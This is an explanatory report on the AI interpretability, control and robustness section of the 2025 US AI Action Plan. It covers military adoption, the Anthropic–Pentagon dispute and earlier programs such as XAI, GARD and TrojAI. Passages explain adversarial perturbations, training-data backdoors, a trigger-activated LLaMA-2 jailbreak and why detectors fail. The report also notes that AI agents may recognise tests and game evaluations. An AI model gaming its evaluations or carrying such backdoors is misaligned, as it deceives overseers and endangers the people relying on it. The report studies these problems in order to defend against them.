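# Interpretability and robustness research in the 2025 US AI Action Plan

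## What did the July 2025 plan ask for?

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* is the Trump administration's national policy document on artificial intelligence. The White House released it on July 23, 2025, with the signatures of Michael Kratsios, the President's assistant for science and technology; David Sacks, his special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, his assistant for national security. Its three "pillars" are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. They contain thirty headings, on subjects from data center permits to chip export controls. Most headings have about a paragraph of reasoning and a list of "Recommended Policy Actions".

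The tenth heading of the plan's first pillar is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The short section under it, on pages 9 and 10, is about research into why AI systems behave as they do and how to make them dependable. AI Forge, a research program that two federal agencies announced in June 2026, originated in this section.

President Trump ordered the plan in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", a written instruction to the executive branch that he signed on January 23, 2025. Section 4 (Federal Register, 2025) gave the holders of the same three offices 180 days to write an action plan for sustaining American dominance in AI. The 180 days ended on July 22, the day before the plan was released.

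### Neither a law nor a budget

The order required certain officials to write a plan but did not require anyone to carry it out, and the three signatories of the plan's introduction call its contents "policy recommendations". A law would have needed a vote in Congress, and so would money, since the Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay out anything that Congress has not appropriated. Federal research money normally reaches a laboratory after the President submits a budget request, Congress passes an appropriation, and an agency makes an award to a research team. A recommended action is none of these steps. An agency could ignore a recommendation without breaking any law, and could follow it only with money that Congress had provided for that purpose or a broader one. Section 6 of the executive order also makes the order itself subject to the availability of appropriations, and gives no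 one a right to enforce it in court.

Federal departments have reason to follow a White House recommendation even when it isn't binding, because the President chooses the people who run them and can dismiss those people. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI on the day of release, thought the plan's value would depend on the executive orders and agency actions that put it into practice. Three executive orders came out with the plan. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *AI in every home*, notes that these orders bind federal agencies, unlike the plan itself. They covered "woke AI" in government, permits for data centers, and exports of American AI, and none was specifically about interpretability research.

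The plan's drafters also could not pay for the research themselves. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told the interview series Statecraft that his office "has no formal power" and controls no budget.

### The problem as the drafters put it

The plan says that engineers know in broad terms how large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) work, but in many cases can't say what led a model to a particular answer. As a result, they may be unable to predict how a given system will behave, and that uncertainty can be an obstacle to using advanced AI in defense, national security and other work where lives are at stake. According to the plan, breakthroughs on these problems would mean the United States could make fuller use of AI in "high-stakes national security domains".

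People can build a language model without knowing why it does what it does, because programmers don't write its behavior line by line. They set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic training process tunes those numbers until the network is good at predicting text. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every number and follow every multiplication that led to an answer, and may still have no idea why the model gave that answer and not another.

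The heading names three fields of research, and the passage defines none of them.

Interpretability research tries to develop methods that help people understand why an AI system behaves as it does, by examining its internal workings or its outputs. For example, if a bank's model denies a loan, the applicant and the bank's lawyers would want to know whether the cause was her income or her ZIP code.

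Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone is deliberately attacking it. For example, if a sender learns that a spam filter blocks "free money" and writes "fr3e m0ney" instead, a robust filter catches that too. A filter can also fail without an attacker, because people's ordinary emails have changed since it was trained. Researchers call this mismatch between the conditions of training and use "distribution shift". The word "robustness" in the plan's heading could cover both kinds of failure, but the action that sets up a research program is limited to "adversarial robustness".

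AI control, in the broad sense, means techniques for keeping a system's behavior within what its operators intend. For example, an office assistant program is under control in this sense if it can prepare a payment but cannot send it until a person approves. Some safety researchers use the phrase more narrowly, for safeguards that should hold even when a model is working against its operators. The plan uses the term "AI control systems" without defining it, so either reading is possible.

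The plan's five sentences of reasoning for these recommendations are all about explaining and predicting a model's behavior. They don't mention attackers or ways to restrain a system whose behavior nobody can predict. The plan therefore recommends work on robustness and control without explaining what is wrong in those fields. The drafters could easily have given an explanation, for example that a military system will have enemies.

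### The three recommended actions

The first action is to "launch a technology development program" on all three subjects, led by DARPA in collaboration with CAISI and NSF.

DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The Eisenhower administration set it up in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and it later paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. It pays universities and companies to work on problems chosen by its program managers, who usually stay only a few years, and it runs no laboratories of its own.

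The National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress created in 1950, is the main federal funder of university research outside medicine. It relies heavily on outside scientists to judge proposals, and much of its money goes to questions the researchers chose themselves.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began in late 2023 under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, set up to test advanced models and work out how to test them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, about seven weeks before the plan came out, and gave it a stronger emphasis on standards and national security. It tested companies' models under voluntary agreements and was not a regulator.

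How the three should divide the work, the drafters left open.

The second action is to "prioritize fundamental advancements" in the same three fields in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan. That plan sets the White House's priorities for AI research across the federal agencies but doesn't provide funding itself. The Biden administration last updated it in 2023. In April 2025 the government's coordination office for computing research asked the public how to rewrite that edition for the next three to five years, in NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence ... Strategic Plan* (2025). Being named a priority in the new edition would be of some value to interpretability, but it would share that status with research on AI capabilities. Under the Action Plan's preceding heading, "Advance the Science of AI", the drafters recommend that the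 same strategic plan also prioritize research on new ways of making AI more capable.

The third action is a "hackathon initiative". A hackathon is a short event, often a weekend, at which programmers work intensively on a set problem. The drafters wanted university talent to test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". They assigned coordination to the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and unnamed "academic partners". They did not name a leader for this group, whereas the first action puts DARPA in charge.

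The passage specifies no funding amount, deadline or measure of success. A program of five million dollars would satisfy the wording as well as one of five hundred million. The heading and the reasoning both refer to breakthroughs, but the passage gives no test for whether one has happened, such as the share of a model's outputs that researchers should be able to explain or a class of attack that a system should withstand. It also does not mention the companies that own the most capable models, although outside researchers can hardly study the inner workings of those models without their help.

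The interpretability passage sets no deadline. That is partly normal for a document of recommendations, but the next section, on evaluations, is more specific and recommends that CAISI convene researchers and agencies "at least twice per year". According to the law firm Akin, in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, Kratsios expected agencies to execute the plan's policies within six to twelve months. DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge in June 2026, which is within that period if announcing a program counts as executing a policy.

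### What the public had asked for in March 2025

The administration asked the public for suggestions before it wrote the plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) appeared on February 6, with responses due by March 15. NITRD has posted 10,068 responses.

The notice's list of possible topics already included "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs" and security against attacks on models, so officials had the subject in mind before anyone submitted a comment. Every respondent also had to agree that the government could reuse the comment without attribution, so officials could have copied a whole paragraph without citing its source. A resemblance between a comment and the plan is therefore weak evidence of influence, though it does show which ideas were under discussion.

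Among the comments considered here, the one from the Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank on innovation policy, most closely resembles the plan. The institute argued that AI's basic capabilities had advanced quickly without equal progress in "robustness, interpretability, verification, and security", because companies put commercial applications first. It wrote that reliability problems were holding back the armed forces' use of AI: current systems offer little view of how they reach decisions, behave unexpectedly in new environments, and have weaknesses that a sophisticated enemy could exploit. It proposed an interpretability effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which the government could coordinate "through defense agencies and spending".

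The plan's diagnosis and its choice of a defense agency resemble those of the Institute for Progress, but the plan leaves out the mechanisms the institute proposed. The institute wanted the military and intelligence agencies to specify what kinds of interpretability they needed. It also wanted prizes for new techniques and advance commitments to buy any solution that met set criteria. These mechanisms require a funder to define success beforehand, which the plan's passage does not do.

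A second comment, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), comes close to the plan's second action. The research nonprofit asked OSTP to include a list of critical AI security technologies in the next update of the national R&D strategy. It also proposed research centers in the Department of Energy's national laboratories to work on topics including explainability and "adversarial resilience." The plan is again less detailed than the request. The institute wanted the strategy to come with technology roadmaps containing benchmarks, milestones, timelines and resource requirements, and a statement of who was responsible for what.

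Other comments said less about the subject. Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for human-centered AI, mentioned robustness and interpretability in one sentence on why federal research funding matters. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) wrote that businesses would fully embrace AI only once it could reliably avoid major errors, and that this would take "new breakthroughs in the science of AI reliability". The main remedy the group proposed was a stronger AI Safety Institute.

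That last group later claimed some credit. MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, the group's statement on the release, lists research on "AI interpretability and control" among the proposals the group had shared with the administration. The word "interpretability" does not appear in the group's March comment. The suggestion may have reached the White House by another route, or MacKenzie may have counted the general plea for reliability as the same thing.

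## Why did the plan justify this research by military reliability, and does the argument hold?

The 2025 AI Action Plan justified interpretability research by its military usefulness. It did not use two other reasons available at the time: people want to know why a model made a decision about them, and some safety researchers worry that people will lose control of systems they don't understand.

The White House didn't explain why it justified this research by military reliability, but the argument fits the rest of the plan. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'*, published the day the plan came out, says the plan treats AI as a winner-take-all competition between great powers, with China as the main rival. People who see AI as a race are more likely to fund research that promises fuller use of AI than research that promises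 caution. The argument also gave DARPA, a military agency, a reason to lead the work. The Institute for Progress had made a similar case to the White House in March.

In brief, the argument has four steps:

1. Developers often cannot explain an output.
2. This can make behavior hard to predict.
3. That can make AI hard to use where lives are at stake.
4. Research breakthroughs would therefore allow fuller use in national security.

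The plan uses "can" in both middle steps, so it claims a difficulty rather than a prohibition. Some supporters went further. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, a commentary by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation from the week of the plan's release, says that in defense and intelligence "unpredictability is unacceptable". That can't be right as it stands, since armies have always relied on soldiers and other things they could not fully predict.

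Few people dispute that developers often cannot explain a model's output. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the June 2026 document that sets out the program's research problems, describes many current interpretability methods as merely correlational. They can show that a feature of the input mattered, but not which internal mechanism caused the decision. The plan's argument is weaker where it connects explanation to prediction.

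### Is testing enough?

An engineer could predict how often an AI system will fail without explaining how it works, by running it many times and counting the failures. Doctors predicted aspirin's effects in a similar way, from watching it work in many patients, for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed how it works in 1971. An explanation also doesn't guarantee a prediction. Physicists know the equations that govern a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, but still can't say where it will be after a few minutes of vigorous swinging.

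Suppose the Pentagon will accept a system only if it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Testers run it *n* times and see no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of that clean record would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers want a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so they need:

0.9999^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

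About 30,000 independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure-rate limit, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million trials. If one trial fails, the 1-in-10,000 limit takes about 47,400 trials instead of 30,000.

A computer can put 30,000 questions to a chatbot in hours, provided that a program can also mark the answers. A team that flies a drone 20 times a day would need more than four years to make 30,000 flights. Simulated flights are much faster, but the results hold only for the simulator until someone shows that it resembles real flight.

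The count also restarts with each new model. The Pentagon already tests this way, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit that the AI company Anthropic brought against the Pentagon. Anthropic can't patch its model Claude like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. Before each new version goes into operational use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behavior with that of other models and people. The government had argued that Claude might contain hidden biases or degrade over time, but the court observed that the government's record did not discuss why testing before deployment would miss such faults.

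That is a fair challenge to the Action Plan too, because the plan never mentions testing as an alternative to explanation. But there are good answers to it, based on the assumptions behind the 30,000 trials.

### What a clean record leaves out

The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble actual use. A system might identify vehicles perfectly in clear air but get half of them wrong in smoke. If the testers work only in clear air, it will pass 30,000 trials without an error. In a battle where one scene in ten is smoky, it will fail 5% of the time, 500 times the rate that the test seemed to rule out. More trials in clear air would not reveal this problem, which is called distribution shift. The testers might think to include smoke, but they can't list every condition that a war will produce.

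According to the AI Forge document, capable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) may learn that they are in a test environment and "game" the evaluation. Thirty thousand trials would then measure how an agent behaves when it recognizes a test, but a commander needs to know how it will behave in the field.

An attacker weakens the guarantee further, because a failure rate is an average over inputs that arrive more or less by chance, and an attacker chooses the inputs. If one input in 10,000 makes the system fail, an enemy who finds such an input can use it every time, making the failure rate under attack 100%. DARPA expects automated adversaries that launch thousands of probing attacks per second. At 1,000 random attempts per second, an attacker with access to the system would find such an input in about ten seconds on average, and one who learned from each failed attempt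 would need less time.

Attackers can also plant a fault before testing by slipping doctored files into the training data. The model may then acquire a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. If the trigger is an unusual string of words, random tests will almost certainly miss it.

In these cases an explanation would be useful even after a model had passed its tests. If researchers could identify how a model recognizes a vehicle, they might find that it depends on a sharp outline, and predict that it would have trouble in smoke before anyone had tested it there. Current methods can only partly do this. A wrong explanation would be worse than none if it made operators trust the system more. The AI Forge document warns that automated explanation could yield "fluent but unfaithful narratives".

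Engineers can also restrict what a system is able to do, so that a surprising output causes little harm, and they can train and monitor it against attack. These methods belong to control and robustness, the two fields whose purpose the plan does not explain. Both fields fit the argument better than the plan shows, because they can make a system safer to use even if nobody learns to explain its outputs.

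So the second step of the argument holds in a narrower form. Testing alone is often enough when failures do little harm and conditions are stable, but not when a rare failure could kill people, the conditions are new and an enemy is looking for the weak point, as is usually the case in war.

### Did unpredictability keep the Pentagon from using AI?

The military adopted AI quickly in the year after the plan, which is evidence that unpredictability did not seriously impede its use. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial AI models. On May 19, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that 1.4 million of the department's 3 million members had used its generative AI tools, up from 80,000. He added that the department had signed agreements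 with "virtually all" the leading frontier model and infrastructure companies to put their products on its classified networks (transcript in Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026).

By September, 1.7 million people had used the portal. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes Michael's deputy James Mazol, who estimated that about 500,000 of them used generative AI nearly every day. The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a larger number from another senior official. A weekly count can't exceed the number of people who have ever used the portal, so the two officials must have counted different things or one of them was wrong. By either count, more than half of the workforce has tried it.

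This growth happened without a breakthrough in interpretability. The department gave its staff access to commercial models, which took contracts and security reviews. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT became an approved tool for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke about the challenges ahead in September, and the one Harper quotes him on is a shortage of computing capacity.

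The plan also identifies other obstacles to AI adoption. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the full text, which, under the heading "Enable AI Adoption", attributes slow adoption in fields such as healthcare to distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complex regulation, and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. The plan covers the Pentagon's adoption of AI under a separate heading and does not make it conditional on interpretability and robustness research.

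The number of people who have used a chatbot is a poor measure of how much the military uses AI where lives are at stake. The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil to help with back-office functions, among other tasks, and an officer who spots a mistake in a draft memo can correct it. Heavy use also doesn't show that the tools are reliable. If 500,000 people each make one request a day and the models fail once in 10,000 requests, there will be 50 failures a day, which would be a nuisance in memos but intolerable in a system that fires missiles.

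Classified uses provide better evidence. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks for which national security agencies were using Claude. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes Claude as deeply embedded in classified systems, including some that the military used in the 2026 war with Iran, where lives were certainly at stake. The military's public position, according to the headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, was that humans make the final decisions.

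This evidence refutes the strong claim that armed forces cannot use AI they cannot predict. It also weakens the plan's suggestion that fuller use depends on research breakthroughs, since most of the increase in use came without any. The weaker claim, that unpredictability affects how the military uses AI, still holds. The military can have a person check a model's output before a weapon is used, but that takes time and helps only if the person notices the error.

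The adoption figures also give another, arguably more urgent, reason for the research. In July 2025 the plan presented unpredictability as an obstacle to future use. A year later the department was relying on these models for serious work, so an undiscovered weakness could already do harm.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon said about autonomous weapons

The plan's argument applies most directly to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed publicly about whether the company's contract could rule out that use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused two uses, and its main reason for refusing autonomous weapons was reliability.

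In his statement of February 26, Amodei wrote that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defense and did not oppose them in principle. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. In a January email to Michael, quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he based the proposed limits on the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

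Amodei's argument is nearly the same as the Action Plan's, and it comes from a manufacturer. It deserves some weight because companies seldom tell an important customer that their product isn't good enough. But Amodei was defending a contract term, and his statement contains no failure rates or test results.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. He still insisted that the department be able to use the models for all lawful purposes, but the Pentagon did not claim that they were reliable enough.

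Michael said on a podcast in March, according to SecurityWeek, that the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy, depending on the risk. In his first example, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what to hit, while an autonomous counterattack would carry little risk because it would happen in space. In his second example, a laser shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

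Michael's case for autonomy in both examples depends less on the quality of the model than on the situation, in which an error would do relatively little harm or a human would be too slow. He says Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, and that he turned them down because he couldn't foresee every use over the next twenty years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. If he is right about the exceptions, the two sides agreed that some defensive tasks could be autonomous but disagreed about who should decide on the rest.

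The plan's argument is strongest in cases like the missile example. The usual remedy for an unpredictable model is to have a person check its output, but there may not be time for that with only 90 seconds to respond.

Michael also used "reliable" in another sense when he said he wanted "a reliable, steady partner", meaning a supplier that would not restrict or withdraw its product. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred it from certain defense work. In his supporting memorandum, Michael described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and said the department would be operating a "black box" under a hostile party's control.

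Two courts have since disagreed about the reasoning. In August, the San Francisco court struck down one designation. It found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model doesn't change and that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A judge in the majority, Gregory Katsas, had said at the May hearing that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In October, Anthropic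 asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as open in November.

If opacity makes Claude a risk, it makes every competing model a risk too, so the Pentagon can't remove that risk by changing suppliers. It would need something like the research in the Action Plan.

The dispute also shows a limit in the plan's last step. Better interpretability might have given both sides evidence about how Claude would perform in a given weapon, and so answered Amodei's objection, but it could not have settled whether a company may restrict how the military uses its product. The research would also be worth funding if it showed that a system already in service was easy to deceive, even though the military should then use that system less.

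### Would companies do the research anyway?

Even if the research is valuable, taxpayers need not fund it if companies will. The Action Plan's passage doesn't address this, but the AI Forge document does. It makes what economists would call a market failure argument, that firms, each acting sensibly, leave undone something that is worth more to the country than it costs. DARPA lists demands that national security places on AI, including life-or-death decisions, actions too fast for ordinary human oversight, old computer systems and strict certification. The document says industry leaves the resulting problems "underfunded and under-explored" because they "lack immediate commercial payoff".

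The obvious objection is that frontier companies already pay for such work. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published interpretability research, and all three try to find weaknesses in their own models before criminals do. They have commercial reasons to do this, since a bank won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if a stranger can trick the agent into transferring money. Amodei's offer of joint research on reliability suggests that at least one company was also willing to work on reliability for military uses.

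The reply is that commercial research won't cover military conditions. One example is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use. A company can usually collect data and retrain its model later. The AI Forge document says this is often too slow for a military unit facing rapidly changing threats, and calls for systems that learn on the spot, although an enemy could then corrupt them by feeding them false data. Another example is an agent that works with files at several levels of classification and must never carry information from one level to another. Businesses keep secrets too, but few routinely face a foreign intelligence service.

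This reply works for only some of the program's problems. Banks and hospitals also need secure limits on AI agents, ways to trace a failure back through a long series of actions, and tests that predict real performance, so companies that sell to them have reason to work on all three.

The Pentagon is also partly responsible for the lack of commercial payoff that DARPA sees, because it is a large customer and could create one. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. It could make evidence of reliability a condition of such contracts, or promise to buy a solution that met set criteria, as the Institute for Progress had proposed.

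A broader economic argument for funding this research doesn't depend on military conditions. Once a method for explaining models is public, every developer can use it, including those that paid nothing toward it. Each company therefore has reason to spend less on such research than it is worth to the industry, or to keep the results secret. That would justify public money for interpretability research at universities even if the armed forces had the same needs as a bank. Neither this argument nor the AI Forge document indicates how much public money is justified, and the document contains no estimate of what companies already spend on these problems.

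## What had the US government already funded, and what did it learn?

DARPA began funding research on explaining AI systems in 2017, and by 2023 US intelligence agencies and NSF were funding research on AI security and safety. Six programs that started before the Action Plan's release in July 2025 are the baseline for judging the plan, since their results would probably have existed without it.

### Explaining a decision to the person who relies on it

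The idea for DARPA's Explainable AI program, XAI, dates from 2015. The agency invited proposals in August 2016, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, who had managed the program, Vorm and colleagues. The explanations were meant more for the people who would use a system, such as intelligence analysts, than for its engineers. Gunning's 2017 progress briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions a user might ask the machine, including "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?"

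*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, divides the work into three parts: making models that are easier to explain, designing ways to present the explanations, and studying the psychology of effective explanations.

A typical explanation in those years was a heat map laid over a picture. One way to make one is to cover a small patch of the picture, run the classifier again and see how far its score drops. If covering the turret lowers the score for "tank" from 0.90 to 0.30, but covering a patch of sky lowers it only to 0.88, the turret is colored red and the sky blue. An analyst who saw red on the sky would have reason to doubt the classification.

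The teams tested explanations by having volunteers do a task with an AI system, with or without explanations, and comparing how well they understood the system, how much they trusted it and how well they did the task. More trust was not always better, because a user who accepts every answer from a system that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time. An explanation improves on that only if it helps the user spot some of the system's mistakes.

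In the retrospective, Gunning and colleagues report that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. But they improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they could make performance worse if they took a lot of effort to read. A funder therefore can't take users' approval as proof that an explanation works. The studies also could not show whether an explanation accurately described what happened inside the model, because a convincing false one might score well with users.

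DARPA was expanding its AI research quickly at the time. Its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $69.2 million in fiscal 2018 and $96.9 million in fiscal 2019 for a project on AI and "human-machine symbiosis". Congress had added $25 million of the 2019 amount, and DARPA requested $161.2 million for 2020. These totals cover a group of programs and don't show what XAI cost.

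### Defending against altered pictures

In February 2019, DARPA (2019) announced a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Its example was a stop sign that someone had slightly altered, which a person would still read correctly but a self-driving car's software classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

Some alterations are too faint for a person to see, and simple arithmetic shows why they can still work. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number in a picture by a weight *w* and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who may change each number by at most *ε* can push every one in the direction that raises the score, which then rises by:

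*ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the average weight is 0.01 in size and the attacker changes each number by 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range, the score moves by about 15. That is enough to change the label if the top labels' scores are a few points apart. Real image classifiers are more complicated, but they behave enough like this one for the attack to work.

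Existing defenses protected against specific attacks that their designers had chosen in advance, and DARPA wanted more general ones. In its solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, DARPA planned several awards for one area and a single award for the other. Intel and Georgia Tech led one team and described their share as a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort.

GARD produced tools for testing defenses, including a testbed called Armory, in which researchers could run a defense against known attacks, change the scenario and run it again (DARPA, 2021). Armory used a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which covers four kinds of attack: altering an input, poisoning the training data, copying a model by querying it, and working out what data a model was trained on. A shared testbed matters because researchers who choose which attacks to test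 their own defense against can easily make it look strong.

In March 2024, DARPA transferred technology from its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). The testbed was useful, but it did not provide the guarantee in the program's name, because a defense that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one.

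### Finding hidden triggers

Besides altering the training data, an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing a model's stored numbers directly. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, ran a program called TrojAI to find backdoors, which it calls trojans. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the program to cover removing backdoors too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the program in detail, including what did not work.

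TrojAI was a series of contests. NIST and its partners prepared sets of models, some clean and some with a trojan. Four research teams wrote detectors, programs that estimate the chance that someone has tampered with a model. The evaluators ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. A main measure was the chance that a detector rated a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. On this scale, 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

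The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's stored numbers without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and when the team had similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion starts with a wrong output and searches for an input that causes it. For an image classifier, software adjusts a meaningless patch step by step until it makes the model give a chosen wrong label. If a very small patch is enough for one label but not for the others, that label may have a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, though it takes a lot of computing.

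Clean models caused false alarms because a model can learn something like a trigger that nobody planted. For example, if most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. The teams also found that detectors fitted too closely to the models of a particular round, and that a method for pictures needed a lot of rework before it could be used on text. There is still no way to be certain of removing a trojan without damaging the model.

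The most worrying result comes from a follow-up to the April 2024 language-model round. The best detectors from four teams had scored a perfect 1.0 in that round, but its trojaned models all responded to their triggers more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in a similar comparison on an earlier question-answering round, the median drop in score was under 0.05. Still, an attacker may not need a reliable trigger. One that works a third of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries.

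TrojAI's researchers also tried to make the triggers they recovered understandable to people. One group used a program to write a caption for each recovered trigger and an image generator to redraw it more clearly. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. The method had the second-best average among the entries, but its results varied widely. 92% of people recognized a clownfish patch, while only 5% recognized an elephant-skin texture, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

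### What language models changed

XAI and GARD began when the leading example of AI was a program that puts one label on one picture. A language model may write hundreds of words, each depending on the ones before it. A heat map of the prompt could show which words affected one word of the answer, but every word of the answer would require a new map, and none of the maps would show what the model did with the information.

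In one experiment in the TrojAI report, researchers examined a version of Meta's LLaMA-2 model that others had trained to give harmful answers whenever a prompt ended in the trigger word "CalatheaOrnata". The model refused a request for help robbing a bank, but agreed when the trigger was added. The researchers then measured attention, the scores that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word as it writes. The trigger got a lot of attention during the harmful answer, but so did the full stops and the labels that mark whose turn it is to speak. An investigator who didn't already know the trigger could easily have overlooked it.

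The researchers had more success with a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal numbers whether the trojan is active. The median score across trojans was 0.993, and the signal was usually present by the fourth of the model's 32 layers. But training a probe required examples of the trojan at work, which the researchers had because they knew the triggers. A buyer who suspects a model but has no trigger to try would find such examples much harder to get.

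Defenses against small changes to pictures did not carry over directly to text either. They depend on *ε*, the most that an attacker may change each number in the picture, such as a pixel's brightness. A word can't be changed by 1% the way brightness can, and a tiny edit like adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning. A person attacking a chatbot may also write the entire prompt, so there is often no original to measure changes against.

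Trigger inversion is also harder with text, because the method works by adjusting a patch gradually, and words can't be adjusted that way. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, since LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, which allows about 10⁴⁵ triggers ten pieces long. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say these models make traditional detection methods obsolete. That is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores of April 2024, unless those scores depended on strong triggers and fairly small models. The program tested no models with more than about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a frontier model has.

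### University research with private money

In February 2023, NSF took up AI safety as a subject in its own right by issuing the solicitation *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It set deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024 and has since archived the notice. The synopsis says that better accuracy is not enough for safety, because systems must also withstand extreme events and someone must monitor them for unsafe behavior.

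NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. A substantial part of the program's funding was therefore private. The exact share of the $10.9 million is unclear because the grant may also have supported proposals from the second deadline.

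Most of the 11 projects were about machines that move or control equipment. University of Virginia researchers planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations and fix the failures. A joint Virginia Tech and Berkeley project was about power systems whose operating conditions change. Only two projects, one led from Harvard and one from UCLA, were directly about AI that generates text or other sequences. Unlike IARPA, NSF did not announce a common test for all the projects, so their results will be harder to combine.

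### Two DARPA programs already under way

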